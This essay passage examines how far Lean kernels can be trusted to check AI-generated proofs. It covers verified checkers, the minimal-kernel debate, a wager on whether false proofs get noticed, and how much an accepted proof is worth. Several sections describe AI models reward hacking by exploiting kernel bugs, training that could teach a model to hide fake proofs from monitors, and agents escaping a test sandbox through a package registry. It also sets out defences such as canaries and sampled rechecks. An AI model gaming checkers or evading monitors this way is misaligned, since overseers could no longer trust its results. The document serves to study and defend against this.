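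Since so many bugs involve inductive types, a kernel that handles those types by a different method is probably more useful than another port. Breitner's lean-inductive-models, which translates inductive types into simpler forms, also caught both exploits of the comparison bug. Nanoda covers a different risk because it runs outside Lean's runtime. They all check the same formal statement, so adding more kernels cannot detect a specification gap.

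AI developers could also keep one kernel out of the reward. They could reward a model for proofs that the official kernel accepts, and later run a sample of those proofs through nanoda. Training would then not reward the model for exploiting bugs specific to nanoda. If nanoda rejected a proof, either nanoda would be wrong or the proof would be an exploit, and someone would have to find out which. By then, the model may already have been rewarded for the exploit. Requiring both kernels to accept each proof during training would withhold that reward, but it would also reward the model for finding proofs that fool both.

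## Whether a kernel can be proved correct or made small enough

Running several kernels makes it harder to get a false proof accepted, but people still trust each kernel mainly because it has passed tests and attacks on it have failed. A soundness proof would cover every file, including those nobody has tried. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls verified checkers the "real fix" for the year's kernel bugs and describes how he came to build one, con-leche. Lean has shipped with it since October 2026. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people turned to con-leche to check it.

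### What a soundness proof establishes

Write K(p, σ), as before, for "the kernel accepts p as a proof of σ", and Prf(p, σ) for "p is a proof of σ". Soundness is the claim

```
∀p ∀σ (K(p, σ) → Prf(p, σ))
```

To prove a kernel correct, someone has to define the rules of the logic mathematically, separately from the program, and show that the program accepts only what the rules allow. This excludes programming mistakes, but the rules themselves could still be inconsistent. The usual way to show that they are consistent is to build a model, which interprets every type as a set and every term as a member of its type's set. The model interprets `False` as the empty set, so `False` has no proof, because a proof would have to be a member of that set.

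The theorem about con-leche covers both parts. According to de Moura, every environment that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. (An environment is a collection of definitions, theorems and axioms.)

Soundness alone doesn't make a kernel useful, since a program that rejects every file is sound. But con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

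Trying to prove a kernel sound can also expose its bugs. In the Collatz case, the official kernel did not check the type of one parameter. A proof that accepted declarations have models would depend on that parameter having the right type, so anyone writing the proof would look for the check and find it missing. De Moura made this point about lean4lean, which had the same bug in a part that nobody had yet verified.

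### Verifying the kernel people already use

Carneiro thinks testing does little to prevent soundness bugs, because they tend to occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong. He wrote lean4lean in Lean partly so he could prove things about it, since Lean can express both programs and theorems about them.

By 2024 he had formally defined Lean's typing rules and proved some basic facts about them. For example, replacing a variable in an expression with a term of the variable's type preserves the expression's type, once the same replacement is made in that type. But he could only conjecture unique typing, the property that if an expression has both type A and type B, then A and B are equal by definition.

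A correctness proof needs unique typing even for simple steps. Suppose the kernel is about to substitute an argument a into the body of a function that expects an input of type A. The typing rules guarantee only that the function has *some* type that fits a, perhaps with input type A′. Unless A and A′ are equal, a may have the wrong type for the function's body. Unique typing, together with a related conjecture about function types, would guarantee that they are equal.

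Carneiro's earlier work on Lean's logic presented unique typing as a theorem, but its proof contained a mistake. The proof sorted typing derivations into numbered stages. It assumed, for example, that substituting a stage-3 term into a stage-5 term gives a result at stage 5, when only stage 8 is guaranteed. The logic's consistency didn't depend on this lemma, because there are other ways to build the model. But verifying the kernel's code requires unique typing in some form.

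At the start of August 2026, lean4lean's consistency proof still didn't cover inductive types, where many kernel bugs have occurred. In October, de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. In early December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the theory behind the verification, though nobody had published the result.

Finishing lean4lean would be valuable even though con-leche exists. Lean4lean's code resembles that of the official C++ kernel, so any step that is hard to prove points to a possible bug in that kernel. The finished proof still wouldn't apply to the C++ kernel itself, which is the one most people rely on.

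Rocq has had a similar project, MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq), for longer. It formalises Rocq's core type theory inside Rocq and includes a type checker proved correct, assuming that computation on well-typed terms always finishes. But Rocq's users normally run a separate kernel, so this proof did not rule out the seven proofs of `False` that Stérin's search found in that kernel in March.

### Building a kernel together with its proof

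Breitner didn't want to wait for lean4lean, so on 30 July, two days after Gopinathan reported the Collatz bug, he asked Claude for a *verifying* checker, one that justifies each step as it runs. The result was a modified version of nanoda containing a small LCF-style proof system for set theory. Whenever the checker simplified an expression e to e′, it also had to prove that the two stood for the same set, and whenever it concluded that e had type t, it had to prove that the set for e was a member of the set for t. If a bug led the checker to take a false step, the proof system would reject it.

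After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. Constructing all those set-theoretic statements took a lot of work. The checker also had the same difficulty as lean4lean with functions and arguments. Knowing that a function applied to an argument stands for some set doesn't show whether the argument is in the function's domain, so the checker had to work out the types again before each such step. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax".

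Con-leche instead has one proof that covers every run. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable and Claude Opus, wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Lean was shipping con-leche by 15 October, eleven weeks after he started on the abandoned version. By comparison, Carneiro and others have worked on lean4lean for years.

Growth in AI search helps the people verifying kernels as well as the people attacking them. Kang and Kim note that looking for a proof of safety is itself a search for a witness, which puts it on the Σ₁ side. A better model may find the proof sooner, and a valid proof stays valid however capable later attackers are.

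The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so an AI that could exploit that kernel could in principle "prove" a broken checker sound. But people can recheck the proof with other kernels and with later, repaired ones. The Lean Kernel Arena has a large test named `con-leche`, apparently this proof, and lean4lean accepts it in about six minutes. Acceptance by nanoda would be stronger evidence, because lean4lean shares so much with the official kernel.

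The proof also has to be updated when the logic changes. While Adjedj simplifies the official kernel, Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its proof. This removes the worry that each new feature or optimisation may add a soundness bug to con-leche, because a change that broke soundness would leave a gap in the proof.

Most users don't get this protection automatically. Lean's new command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. Only the `--paranoid` option adds con-leche, nanoda, lean4lean and a fifth kernel called con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, which might cause the normal version to give a wrong answer.

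### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

All this effort goes into verifying a complicated program, but Paulson, writing just after the false Collatz disproof, argued that most of the complexity shouldn't be in the kernel. Lean and Rocq build inductive types and recursion into the kernel instead of deriving them outside it. Paulson criticized this approach by quoting Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil".

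The even numbers show the difference. A Lean user can define them by two clauses: 0 is even, and if n is even, so is n + 2. The kernel then generates a principle of induction for the definition, and a mistake in the code that does this can lead to a proof of `False`. In set theory or HOL, one can start with an operator on sets of numbers:

F(X) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n ∈ X}

A set X is closed if it contains everything in F(X), that is, if it contains 0 and contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. The even numbers are defined as the numbers that belong to every closed set. Induction then has a short proof. If a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 2 whenever it holds for n, then the numbers with that property form a closed set, so every even number has it. Software outside the kernel can automate this construction.

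The same approach works for much more complicated definitions. Berghofer and Wenzel's *Inductive datatypes in HOL* describes an Isabelle package that builds mutually recursive, indirectly recursive and infinitely branching datatypes entirely from definitions. Recursive functions take more work, because the package's author has to prove that a suitable function exists before anyone can use it. Paulson compares this kind of work to "breaking rocks", but the author has to do it only once.

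Paulson recommends HOL Light to people who care most about soundness. Its kernel is a few hundred lines of code with ten basic rules of inference, compared with about 8,000 lines for Lean's. A mathematician could read HOL Light's kernel in an afternoon. Small size doesn't guarantee soundness, though, because a flaw can be in a rule that looks harmless, as Saaltink and Jones found with one of HOL's rules for definitions.

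Candle, a version of HOL Light, removes more of the remaining doubt. It runs on CakeML, a dialect of the ML language with a verified compiler. Candle's developers proved that any theorem the running machine code produces is true in HOL's standard interpretation. Paulson calls it "the ultimate" choice for soundness. Carneiro's Metamath Zero also aims for a checker verified down to machine code, but it uses a much simpler proof language. Its proof files spell out almost every step, so the checker has to infer very little.

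Paulson also objects to storing proofs. *Why don't you use dependent types?* (Paulson 2025) calls proof objects "completely unnecessary and a huge waste of space", since LCF-style systems work without them. *Why not just use Lean?* (Paulson 2026) adds that Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so nothing later can depend on which one it keeps. After the Collatz episode, Paulson compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

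He also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the kernel bugs that Selsam had found by then. Selsam was already hunting for bugs, so nanoda didn't discover them, but it would have protected anyone who used it as a backup.

### What the larger kernel buys

The best argument for storing proofs is that people can then check a stranger's work without running the stranger's code. In an LCF-style system, a proof is a program that calls the kernel's rules, so checking it means running that program alongside the kernel and relying on the ML system to stop it from forging a theorem. Candle's developers verified the ML system too, which addresses much of this concern, but most HOL systems lack such verification. A Lean export contains no code to run, and de Moura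 considers this isolation one of the main advantages of proof terms.

De Moura accepts part of Paulson's complaint about size. He writes that the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to the largest Lean projects.

Computation is the other main reason for a large kernel. *Formal proofs are not just deduction steps* (Mathematics and Computation, 2016) notes that traditional logic studies what people can prove in principle and leaves computation to another discipline. Lean's kernel has to compute as well as check deductions, because Lean's types can mention values. A list of length 2 + 2 and a list of length 4 have the same type only because the kernel can calculate that 2 + 2 is 4. If this equation were available only as a theorem, the user would have to convert between the two types by hand. HOL's types can't mention numbers in this way, so the problem doesn't arise there.

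Paulson says he isn't sure why systems like Lean don't build recursion from simpler parts, but he suspects a technical reason. This difference between calculated and proved equality is probably a large part of that reason. Someone can construct a complicated inductive type from simpler ones and prove that its computation rules hold, but the kernel won't apply those rules automatically.

As ammkrn explains in *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*, Lean turns nested inductive types into simpler ones. This is a little of the construction Paulson wants, but unfortunately Lean does it inside the kernel, where the Collatz bug was.

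Breitner took the idea much further in lean-inductive-models, a by-product of his abandoned checker that he announced in August. The tool runs outside the kernel and can construct any Lean inductive type from five basic ones:

- equality
- quotients
- a type with a single member
- pairs in which the second part's type may depend on the first part
- the natural numbers

The tool also produces ordinary Lean proofs that the constructed type obeys the expected computation rules. If the official kernel had generated a bad rule, as in the August comparison bug, the tool would fail to prove that rule. A checker that used these models would need built-in rules for only five inductive types, plus the machinery to translate calculated equalities into proved ones.

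This weakens the link Paulson draws between storing proofs and trusting the kernel with inductive types, because Lean can keep its stored proofs and still move much of that trust out of the kernel. But Lean's users would lose a lot of convenience if the kernel stopped computing with those types, so a separate, stricter check of finished proofs looks more realistic than replacing the everyday kernel.

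### What Gödel's theorem leaves unproved

A soundness proof always rests on an assumption. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but then we have to assume that the stronger theory is consistent. The proof for con-leche assumes that the set theory used in its model is consistent. MetaRocq assumes that computation always finishes, which would imply that Rocq's logic is consistent.

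More search could expose a contradiction only if the theory is inconsistent. The contradiction would then have a finite proof, which a strong enough AI might find and a correct kernel would accept. Kang and Kim think it is much better to assume a theory is consistent than to have to trust each new program separately, because everyone who works in the theory shares that assumption and logicians have studied it for a century.

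Consistency is also enough to guarantee the truth of many important theorems. Suppose Lean proved Goldbach's conjecture, but some even number greater than 2 were not the sum of two primes. Lean could also prove the counterexample by a finite calculation, so its logic would be inconsistent. The same argument applies to every Π₁ statement, including a well-known equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis.

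Bresolin and Mamino prove an equivalence for a wider class of statements, those about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Such a statement has a proof in Lean's type theory if and only if it has one in standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Mathematicians who already trust that set theory therefore take on no extra logical risk by using Lean for these statements.

### Where an attacker can still search

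Kang and Kim list four conditions for relying on a proof that a deployed system is safe. The verifier must be sound, the theory must be consistent, the definitions must express what people mean, and the mathematical model must match the system as deployed. If the verifier has a valid soundness proof, search can't find a soundness bug, at least in the checking algorithm. Search also can't make a consistent theory inconsistent. But it can still exploit definitions that don't express what people mean, or differences between the model and the deployed system.

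People still have to check definitions even when a kernel is verified. A verified kernel will accept a valid proof of a badly worded theorem, as any kernel should. Someone also has to read the kernel's own soundness theorem, because if its definition of "accepts" described a different function from the one the program calls, the proof could be valid while the program remained unsound. But people can concentrate on this one theorem, whereas every new research result brings its own statements to check.

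A proof checker's soundness proof depends on the fourth condition even when the checker is used for pure mathematics, because the checker runs on real computers. Kang and Kim think the condition matters for security but not for pure mathematics, because the Riemann zeta function "is not deployed anywhere", which is true of the function but not of the program that checks theorems about it. Their example from July shows how a soundness proof could fail. OpenAI's tests had treated the package registry as a channel for fetching packages, but agents could also make the real registry send its own requests. The agents would still have escaped even if there had been a valid safety proof for the tested model.

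For con-leche, the main gap of this kind is between the Lean source code and the compiled program. The proof is about a mathematical function, but the program also depends on Lean's compiler, runtime and library for large numbers. The proof doesn't cover bugs like the reference count overflow in August, so an attacker could keep looking for them.

Con-ron is meant to cover that gap. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that Lean's compiler or runtime and the Rust compiler would have the same bug, so he recommends running both kernels. This seems right for accidental failures, but an attacker might combine two different bugs, as happened with the Collatz file. Both kernels rely on the same soundness theorem, so running the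 second gives no protection if that theorem is misstated. Candle's proof extends through the compiler to the machine code, so Candle doesn't need a second program to cover this gap.

Even Candle's proof has to rely on a model of the hardware that runs the machine code. On a real machine, a stray bit flip could turn a rejection into an acceptance, and this becomes more likely to happen at least once as the number of attempts grows. Rerunning accepted proofs on another machine would catch nearly all such accidents. Deliberate attacks are harder to rule out, because a program can flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. An attacker who can only submit a plain data file has much less control over those accesses than one who can run code on the machine, so keeping untrusted code off the checking computer still matters after the kernel has been verified.

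## Whether a false proof that passes would be noticed

Attackers can still search for exploits when a checker's kernel is verified, so some exploits will probably always exist. The harm they do depends partly on whether people notice a false proof soon after it passes. In September 2026, two formal methods specialists bet $256 on that question.

### Forty-eight hours of expert attention

One of them is Max von Hippel, who has worked on formal methods for about eight years and has a background in cybersecurity. The other is Thomas, the Lean metaprogrammer who argued that "Lean is finite". He is almost certainly Thomas R. Murrills of the Mathlib Initiative, who gave the talk *Better living through metaprogramming* in January 2026.

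Von Hippel wins if, within a year of the announcement, all of this happens:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it on Lean's forum, for example because it claims to settle something significant.
- Despite their attention, at least 48 hours go by before anyone discovers that the proof is flawed.
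- The flaw is either a subtle misstatement of the theorem or a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean, "construed broadly".

The loser pays the winner's chosen charity. Misstatements count, so Murrills could lose even if every kernel were perfect. He admits that he gave misstatements little thought.

The terms don't specify which kernels comparator has to run. The Nanoda kernel is optional for people who install comparator themselves, but de Moura writes that the public website, Comparator Live, now runs it by default. A false proof that only the official kernel accepts might therefore pass on a local installation without Nanoda but fail on the website.

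For von Hippel to win the bet, someone also has to find the flaw. A false proof that nobody detects counts in Murrills's favour, so the bet can't measure undetected exploits, which would worry people most.

The false Collatz disproof wouldn't have won von Hippel the bet even if it had come later. Von Hippel accepts that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat. He expects a future fake to survive that kind of review.

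### Training that rewards cheating

Von Hippel argues that AI companies have a financial incentive to use tasks that a program can mark, and he considers theorem proving the best one available. Reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, so he finds it "pretentious and silly" to pretend that Lean will be an exception. He suspects that models may already have cheated in Lean, because it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of their soundness bugs on purpose or stumbled on some while cheating. According to de Moura, at least the July bugs came from a deliberate search.

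Both men worry that such training might produce a model that has learned to get false proofs past both Lean's kernel and the AI monitors that check for cheating. Such a model could probably fool many people too.

Whether training teaches a model to hide false proofs depends on how the company uses its monitors. If only the checker sets the reward, a fake that a reader would spot at a glance gets the same reward as a subtle one, so the model doesn't learn to hide its cheating. DeepSeek's prover, for example, used a trick that was easy to see. But if a monitor's verdict also affects the reward, obvious fakes get less reward than subtle ones, and training starts to favour concealment. A company that responds to cheating by adding a monitor to the reward could create the skilled deceiver that von Hippel fears.

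### Why a hack may be hard to hide

Murrills agrees that models will cheat. He took the other side because he thinks experts can expose a fake once they suspect one.

Lean lets programmers inspect almost everything it does, from the source text to the final proof term. A hack built to get past the kernel also has to look normal in every other view, and Murrills thinks most hacks are too brittle for that. His example is the malformed type in the Collatz file. If someone writes it back out as ordinary source code, Lean's front end rejects it, and Lean's interactive viewer also produces an error. A program could run the source-code test on every declaration in a project.

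He also thinks hostile code is easy to spot. To change how Lean processes a file, an attacker has to use a few distinctive functions, which a reviewer can often find with a text search. Disguising those functions requires other suspicious functions. An exploit of the kernel has to pass through Lean's inert export file, where experts can examine the suspect terms for as long as they like.

The export file makes an investigation safe, but someone still has to start one. It also doesn't protect against a misstated theorem, which looks ordinary in every view because it is well-formed. Murrills worries about the volume of code. He expects people to catch an exploit in a small file easily, but calls a small exploit in a huge file "a completely different story", since AI models can produce 100 million lines of code.

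### Famous claims attract readers

People closely examine a proof that claims to settle a famous problem, as Bastounis and colleagues did with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Experts are also suspicious from the start if the claim is surprising, as a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would be.

Even a famous theorem's proof can be hard to check. When Anthropic asked the blogger who writes Xena to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, the blogger's computer ran out of memory compiling it. The blogger refused to make any claims about the proof until it compiled, so Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Reading the code would take much more work than compiling it, since someone who read a thousand lines a day would need over 35 years.

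Each result gets less scrutiny when many important ones arrive together. OpenAI's manuscripts of 6 October 2026 covered 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. There had already been three withdrawals and 14 repairs by then, so someone had found a serious mistake within days. Xena attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error, in papers without Lean code.

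Five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically run the basic tests that Xena recommends on the papers with Lean code. The blog's author had no reason to expect failures. But for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For one paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so this wasn't cheating, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have thought that Lean had checked the paper's main theorem.

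*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) predicts that human attention will not keep up with AI-generated proofs. In 1979, DeMillo and Lipton argued with Alan Perlis that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. They call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" because it produces proofs faster than people can absorb them. This seems too pessimistic about detection, since software can recheck every proof and AI models can read far more than people can. But the question here is whether anyone would notice a flaw that the software has already missed, and that may well require the human attention that is in short supply.

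### The lemma nobody reads

A false proof would be much harder to notice in a routine lemma than in a headline theorem. The final theorem might be true, widely believed and carefully stated, but if one of its 100,000 lemmas relied on an exploit, the whole development would still pass. Experts would never discuss that lemma on the forum, and the wager wouldn't count it.

Mathematicians who use a false lemma sometimes discover the mistake because it leads to something absurd. But an exploit can also "prove" a lemma that happens to be true. No contradiction follows from a true lemma, so the only way to find the fake proof is to examine it.

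Murrills's automated tests are the best answer to this, because a program can examine millions of lines more consistently than a person can. They will raise false alarms, however, since Lean can't always parse its own printed output. If a project has 500,000 declarations and one in a hundred fails the test for a harmless reason, someone has 5,000 failures to look into, and a false proof may be among them. A stronger AI could do much of that work, though people would then be relying on its judgement.

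Rute suggested in October 2025 that developers use a program to check the long proof and extract the theorem with the definitions it depends on, so that people would have only a short piece of Lean to read. Comparator's challenge files work this way, but the piece left to read can still be long. The Xena blog describes a proof by the AI company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions. The blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

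According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable up to a point, because if a definition left out one of the sporadic groups, the theorem would be false and could not be proved without an exploit. But a definition that was too loose would let extra groups onto the list, making the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so a proof would not reveal the error. The argument also assumes that the proof is genuine, so it can't help anyone who suspects an exploit.

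Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, shows how little it takes to misstate a theorem. His Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture in effect requires only two primes whose sum, minus the target number, is zero. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers gives zero where the result would be negative, so 3 + 3 − 20 is zero, and the pair 3 and 3 satisfies the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels on Comparator Live correctly accepted the proof of this statement. Karazoupis tested the even numbers from 6 to two million and found that the pair adds up to the target only for 6. Most Lean experts would spot the error in a one-line statement, so it probably wouldn't win von Hippel his bet. The same subtraction halfway through 5,600 lines of definitions would be much harder to spot.

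### Passing unnoticed during training

Nobody reads most of the proofs the checker accepts during training. GasStationManager pointed out in May 2025 that this setup rewards models for breaking the checker, "but when they do break the proof checker, we would not be notified."

Developers watch the overall pass rate, so they may notice a false proof if it works on many problems. Suppose a model correctly proves 40% of its training problems, then finds a proof of `False` that it can use anywhere. Its pass rate will rise towards 100%, which should make developers suspicious. But if the exploit works on only one in 500 of the problems the model can't solve, the pass rate will rise by about 0.1 percentage points, which is too little for anyone to notice.

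The Chinese delivery company Meituan caught a case of the first kind while training a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the pass rate surged around step 80 because the model was cheating. Meituan's LongCat team repaired the reward and rechecked 1,024 cases, one layer of verification at a time. The team's checks parse the Lean code and compare it with the original statement to find changes to the theorem, invented axioms and other tricks.

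An audit like Meituan's is useful, but it covers one model at one stage of training and counts only the cheating that the improved checks can detect. Meituan's compilation server also used Lean 4.15, and Bodla and Yang later found that DeepSeek's hidden `sorry` still passed in that version. Meituan's extra checks may have caught that trick, but if the model had used it only occasionally, the surge in the pass rate wouldn't have revealed it.

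Other figures are even less informative about training. Bodla and Yang, for example, tested a finished model. They caution that they aren't Lean experts and that their search for known suspicious patterns couldn't rule out undocumented exploits. No laboratory seems to have published a count of proofs that fooled Lean's kernel itself during training.

In December 2025, Rute wrote that AI systems had so far only rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a proof look believable. He was well placed to know about the cases people had noticed, but nobody could count any that had gone unnoticed.

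### Planting false statements

GasStationManager wanted to mix known false statements, called canaries, into the training problems, so that an accepted proof of one would alert developers. Rute believed, from memory, that competitions for automatic theorem provers already begin with a similar soundness test.

If 1% of the training problems are canaries and the model is equally likely to cheat on any problem, it will receive on average 99 undeserved rewards on ordinary problems before it cheats on a canary and sets off the alarm. Models mostly cheat where they can't find a real proof, though, so if only a tenth of the ordinary problems are hard enough to lead to cheating, the average falls to about ten. But if the model is ten times less likely to cheat on a canary than on an ordinary problem, perhaps because canaries look odd, the average rises from 99 to about 990.

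Canaries, false statements planted to catch a prover that cheats, have to look like ordinary hard problems. Developers could make them by removing a necessary condition from a true theorem and proving in Lean that a counterexample exists. Benchmarks already contain some by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues in effect ran a small canary test when they gave two AI provers 20 unprovable problems, and both provers passed. At 95% confidence, a test of 20 problems rules out only cheating rates above about 14% on such statements.

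GasStationManager also suggested including both a statement and its negation. At most one of them can have a valid proof, so if both pass, at least one of the proofs is invalid. The developers don't need to know which statement is false, so they can use open conjectures. This test misses a model that cheats on one statement and can't prove the other, but it should catch a model with an exploit that works on any statement.

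The negation has to cover the whole statement. For example, the negation of "every number with property H also has property C" is "some number has H but not C". If a developer instead writes "every number with H lacks C", both versions can have valid proofs when no number has H. Finding both proofs would then be useful for detecting contradictory hypotheses, but it could be mistaken for evidence of a kernel bug.

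### Rechecking samples and reading proofs

Developers can also run a sample of accepted proofs through other kernels. If they recheck a share s of the proofs and k of them contain exploits that the other kernel would reject, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

With a 1% sample, 100 such exploits have a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm, and 300 have a 95% chance. A widespread exploit will turn up quickly, but one that appears only a handful of times probably won't. Instead of sampling at random, developers could recheck more efficiently by choosing proofs that are surprisingly short or that pass on problems the model had always failed. Rute proposed occasionally translating Lean proofs into other logics so that proof assistants such as Rocq could check them.

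A language model could instead read each proof as a mathematician would, without access to Lean. In May 2025, GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on the false proof that DeepSeek's prover had written for an olympiad-style problem. Both models identified that the `apply?` line proved nothing. But when Thomas Zhu read their answers, he found that o3 had also reported several errors that did not exist and Opus 4 had missed real ones.

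Both models did worse on a valid DeepSeek proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors. They understood the mathematics but couldn't follow a long chain of tactics, and both wrongly called the proof invalid. GasStationManager thought these two proofs were extreme cases, and the models generally did better on a few others. Today's models are far stronger, so the error rates from this small trial are out of date.

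One of its results may still matter. When GasStationManager asked the models to check only the intermediate claims in each proof, ignoring the tactics, they approved both proofs, including the fake. He said the gap in the fake came where DeepSeek's model was trying to prove the well-known inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, which is true. But Zhu had pointed out that the Lean version divided natural numbers, so the exponent 1/m was 0 whenever m was above 1. As written, the line means that the average of any two or more non-negative numbers is at least 1, which is false if they are all 0. The models had approved the line as if it stated the true inequality.

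Such a reader is therefore weakest on specification gaps. It is more useful when someone uses a proof of `False` to "prove" a false theorem, because the written argument must then contain a false or missing step.

GasStationManager wanted to train the reader with a proper scoring rule, which pays most, on average, for an honest statement of confidence. For example, a reader who gives a proof probability q of being valid could earn

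1 − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. A reader who is 70% confident expects 0.79 for answering 70% and only 0.70 for claiming certainty. The difficulty is finding y. If the developers take it from Lean's verdict, the reader learns to predict what Lean accepts, including the exploits. They would have to train it on cases where they know the answer by other means, such as canaries or proofs that failed a later recheck.

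Developers also have to decide how to use the reader's objections. If they use them only to alert people, the prover gets no reward for fooling the reader. Subtracting points for each objection removes some false rewards, but it also trains the prover to write fakes that the reader accepts.

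## What a checked proof from an automated researcher is worth

Someone who receives a Lean proof from an AI company usually can't see how the company trained its model or which accepted proofs it audited. They know the theorem and that the checker accepted the proof. How much they should trust the proof depends on how likely the system was to find a real proof of that theorem.

### The same checker on an easy theorem and a hard one

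Suppose a search on some problem ends in a genuine proof with chance v, in an exploit with chance e, and otherwise in nothing. An accepted proof is then genuine with probability

v / (v + e).

This applies the earlier formula for the share of exploits among a model's rewards to the worth of a checked proof. The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured e for a real system.

Suppose e, the chance that the system gets an invalid proof accepted by exploiting the checker, is one in 10,000. If the system can prove a routine lemma 90% of the time, an accepted proof of that lemma is genuine with probability 0.9/0.9001, or 99.99%. If it has a one in 100,000 chance of proving a famous conjecture, the probability that an accepted proof is genuine falls to 0.00001/0.00011, or about 9%. Ten out of eleven accepted proofs of the conjecture would be exploits, even though the model and the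 checker are the same in both cases.

A proof of `False` can be used to prove any theorem, so e is about the same for the conjecture and the lemma, but v is 90,000 times lower for the conjecture. The most doubtful claims are therefore those the system was least likely to prove, which also tend to make the news. The problem may be somewhat worse in practice, because a model that cheats mostly when it is stuck will have a higher e on the conjecture.

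A conjecture can still be true if its proof is fake. If mathematicians were 95% sure of it beforehand, the proof's acceptance should raise their confidence only to about 95.5% (a 9% chance that the proof is genuine, plus 95% of the remaining 91%).

A second checker helps by lowering e. The table shows the probability that an accepted proof is genuine, again assuming e is one in 10,000 for the first checker.

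| Chance of a genuine proof, v | One checker | Second checker passes 1 exploit in 5 | Second checker passes 1 exploit in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.99% | 99.998% | 99.9998% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 0.00001 | 9% | 33% | 83% |

The one-in-five rate comes from nanoda's record on the summer's five relevant bugs, and the one-in-fifty rate comes from Knight and Leveson's experiment. For 99% confidence in the conjecture, the second checker would have to stop all but about one exploit in a thousand. If the search has already found a way past both checkers, as in the Collatz file, confidence in the conjecture stays at 9%.

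To estimate v, outsiders need to know how often the search failed. When OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't revealed how many problems it had tried without success.

### The October catalogue

OpenAI's catalogue of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of roughly 4,000 that an unreleased model had attempted. Kang and Kim report that the number of manuscripts had fallen to 719 by 9 October, which fits the three early withdrawals. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About a fifth of the results were counterexamples.

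OpenAI's mathematics results came from modest search pressure. The company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

If Leech and colleagues are right that 42% of the 372 problems have a complete Lean proof, that is about 156 of the 4,000, or 4%. With the illustrative e of one in 10,000, we would expect 0.4 exploits in the whole run, so well over 99% of the Lean proofs would be genuine. But 4% is an average over problems of very different difficulty, and v may have been tiny for the hardest ones. In the Computational Complexity post *Open No More* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls the release more progress than his field had made in three decades,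 but he also points out that the model solved under 10% of what it was given.

The order of work is reassuring, though. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that, for the August results, people and the model wrote up each argument as a paper before the model formalized it. If the October results followed the same order, the model had a written argument to follow and was not simply searching for anything Lean would accept. Readers can then compare the Lean proof with that argument. The danger of such a search is greatest where the written argument has a gap that the model can't fill.

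Other counts differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. The Xena blog's figure was higher, but it was a share of the manuscripts rather than the problems. OpenAI was also still adding files.

The review labels are easy to misread, because neither one shows that a mathematician has compared the Lean theorem with the problem. According to Kang and Kim, the catalogue of Lean files lists its review status as "unchecked". This presumably means that nobody had reviewed the formal statements, since running Lean on the files is a separate step. The August release used the label "agent-reviewed", which noze, a technology firm, takes to mean that peer review had yet to begin, in its article *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's index of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning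 in the repository that some of the papers without Lean code "could have issues".

The August files made the comparison easier than usual by listing twelve main theorems, each with its exact Lean name, file and axioms. A reader had twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. After an OpenAI model solved Erdős's unit distance problem in May, nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a 19-page companion paper, but nobody could organise that for 372 problems at once.

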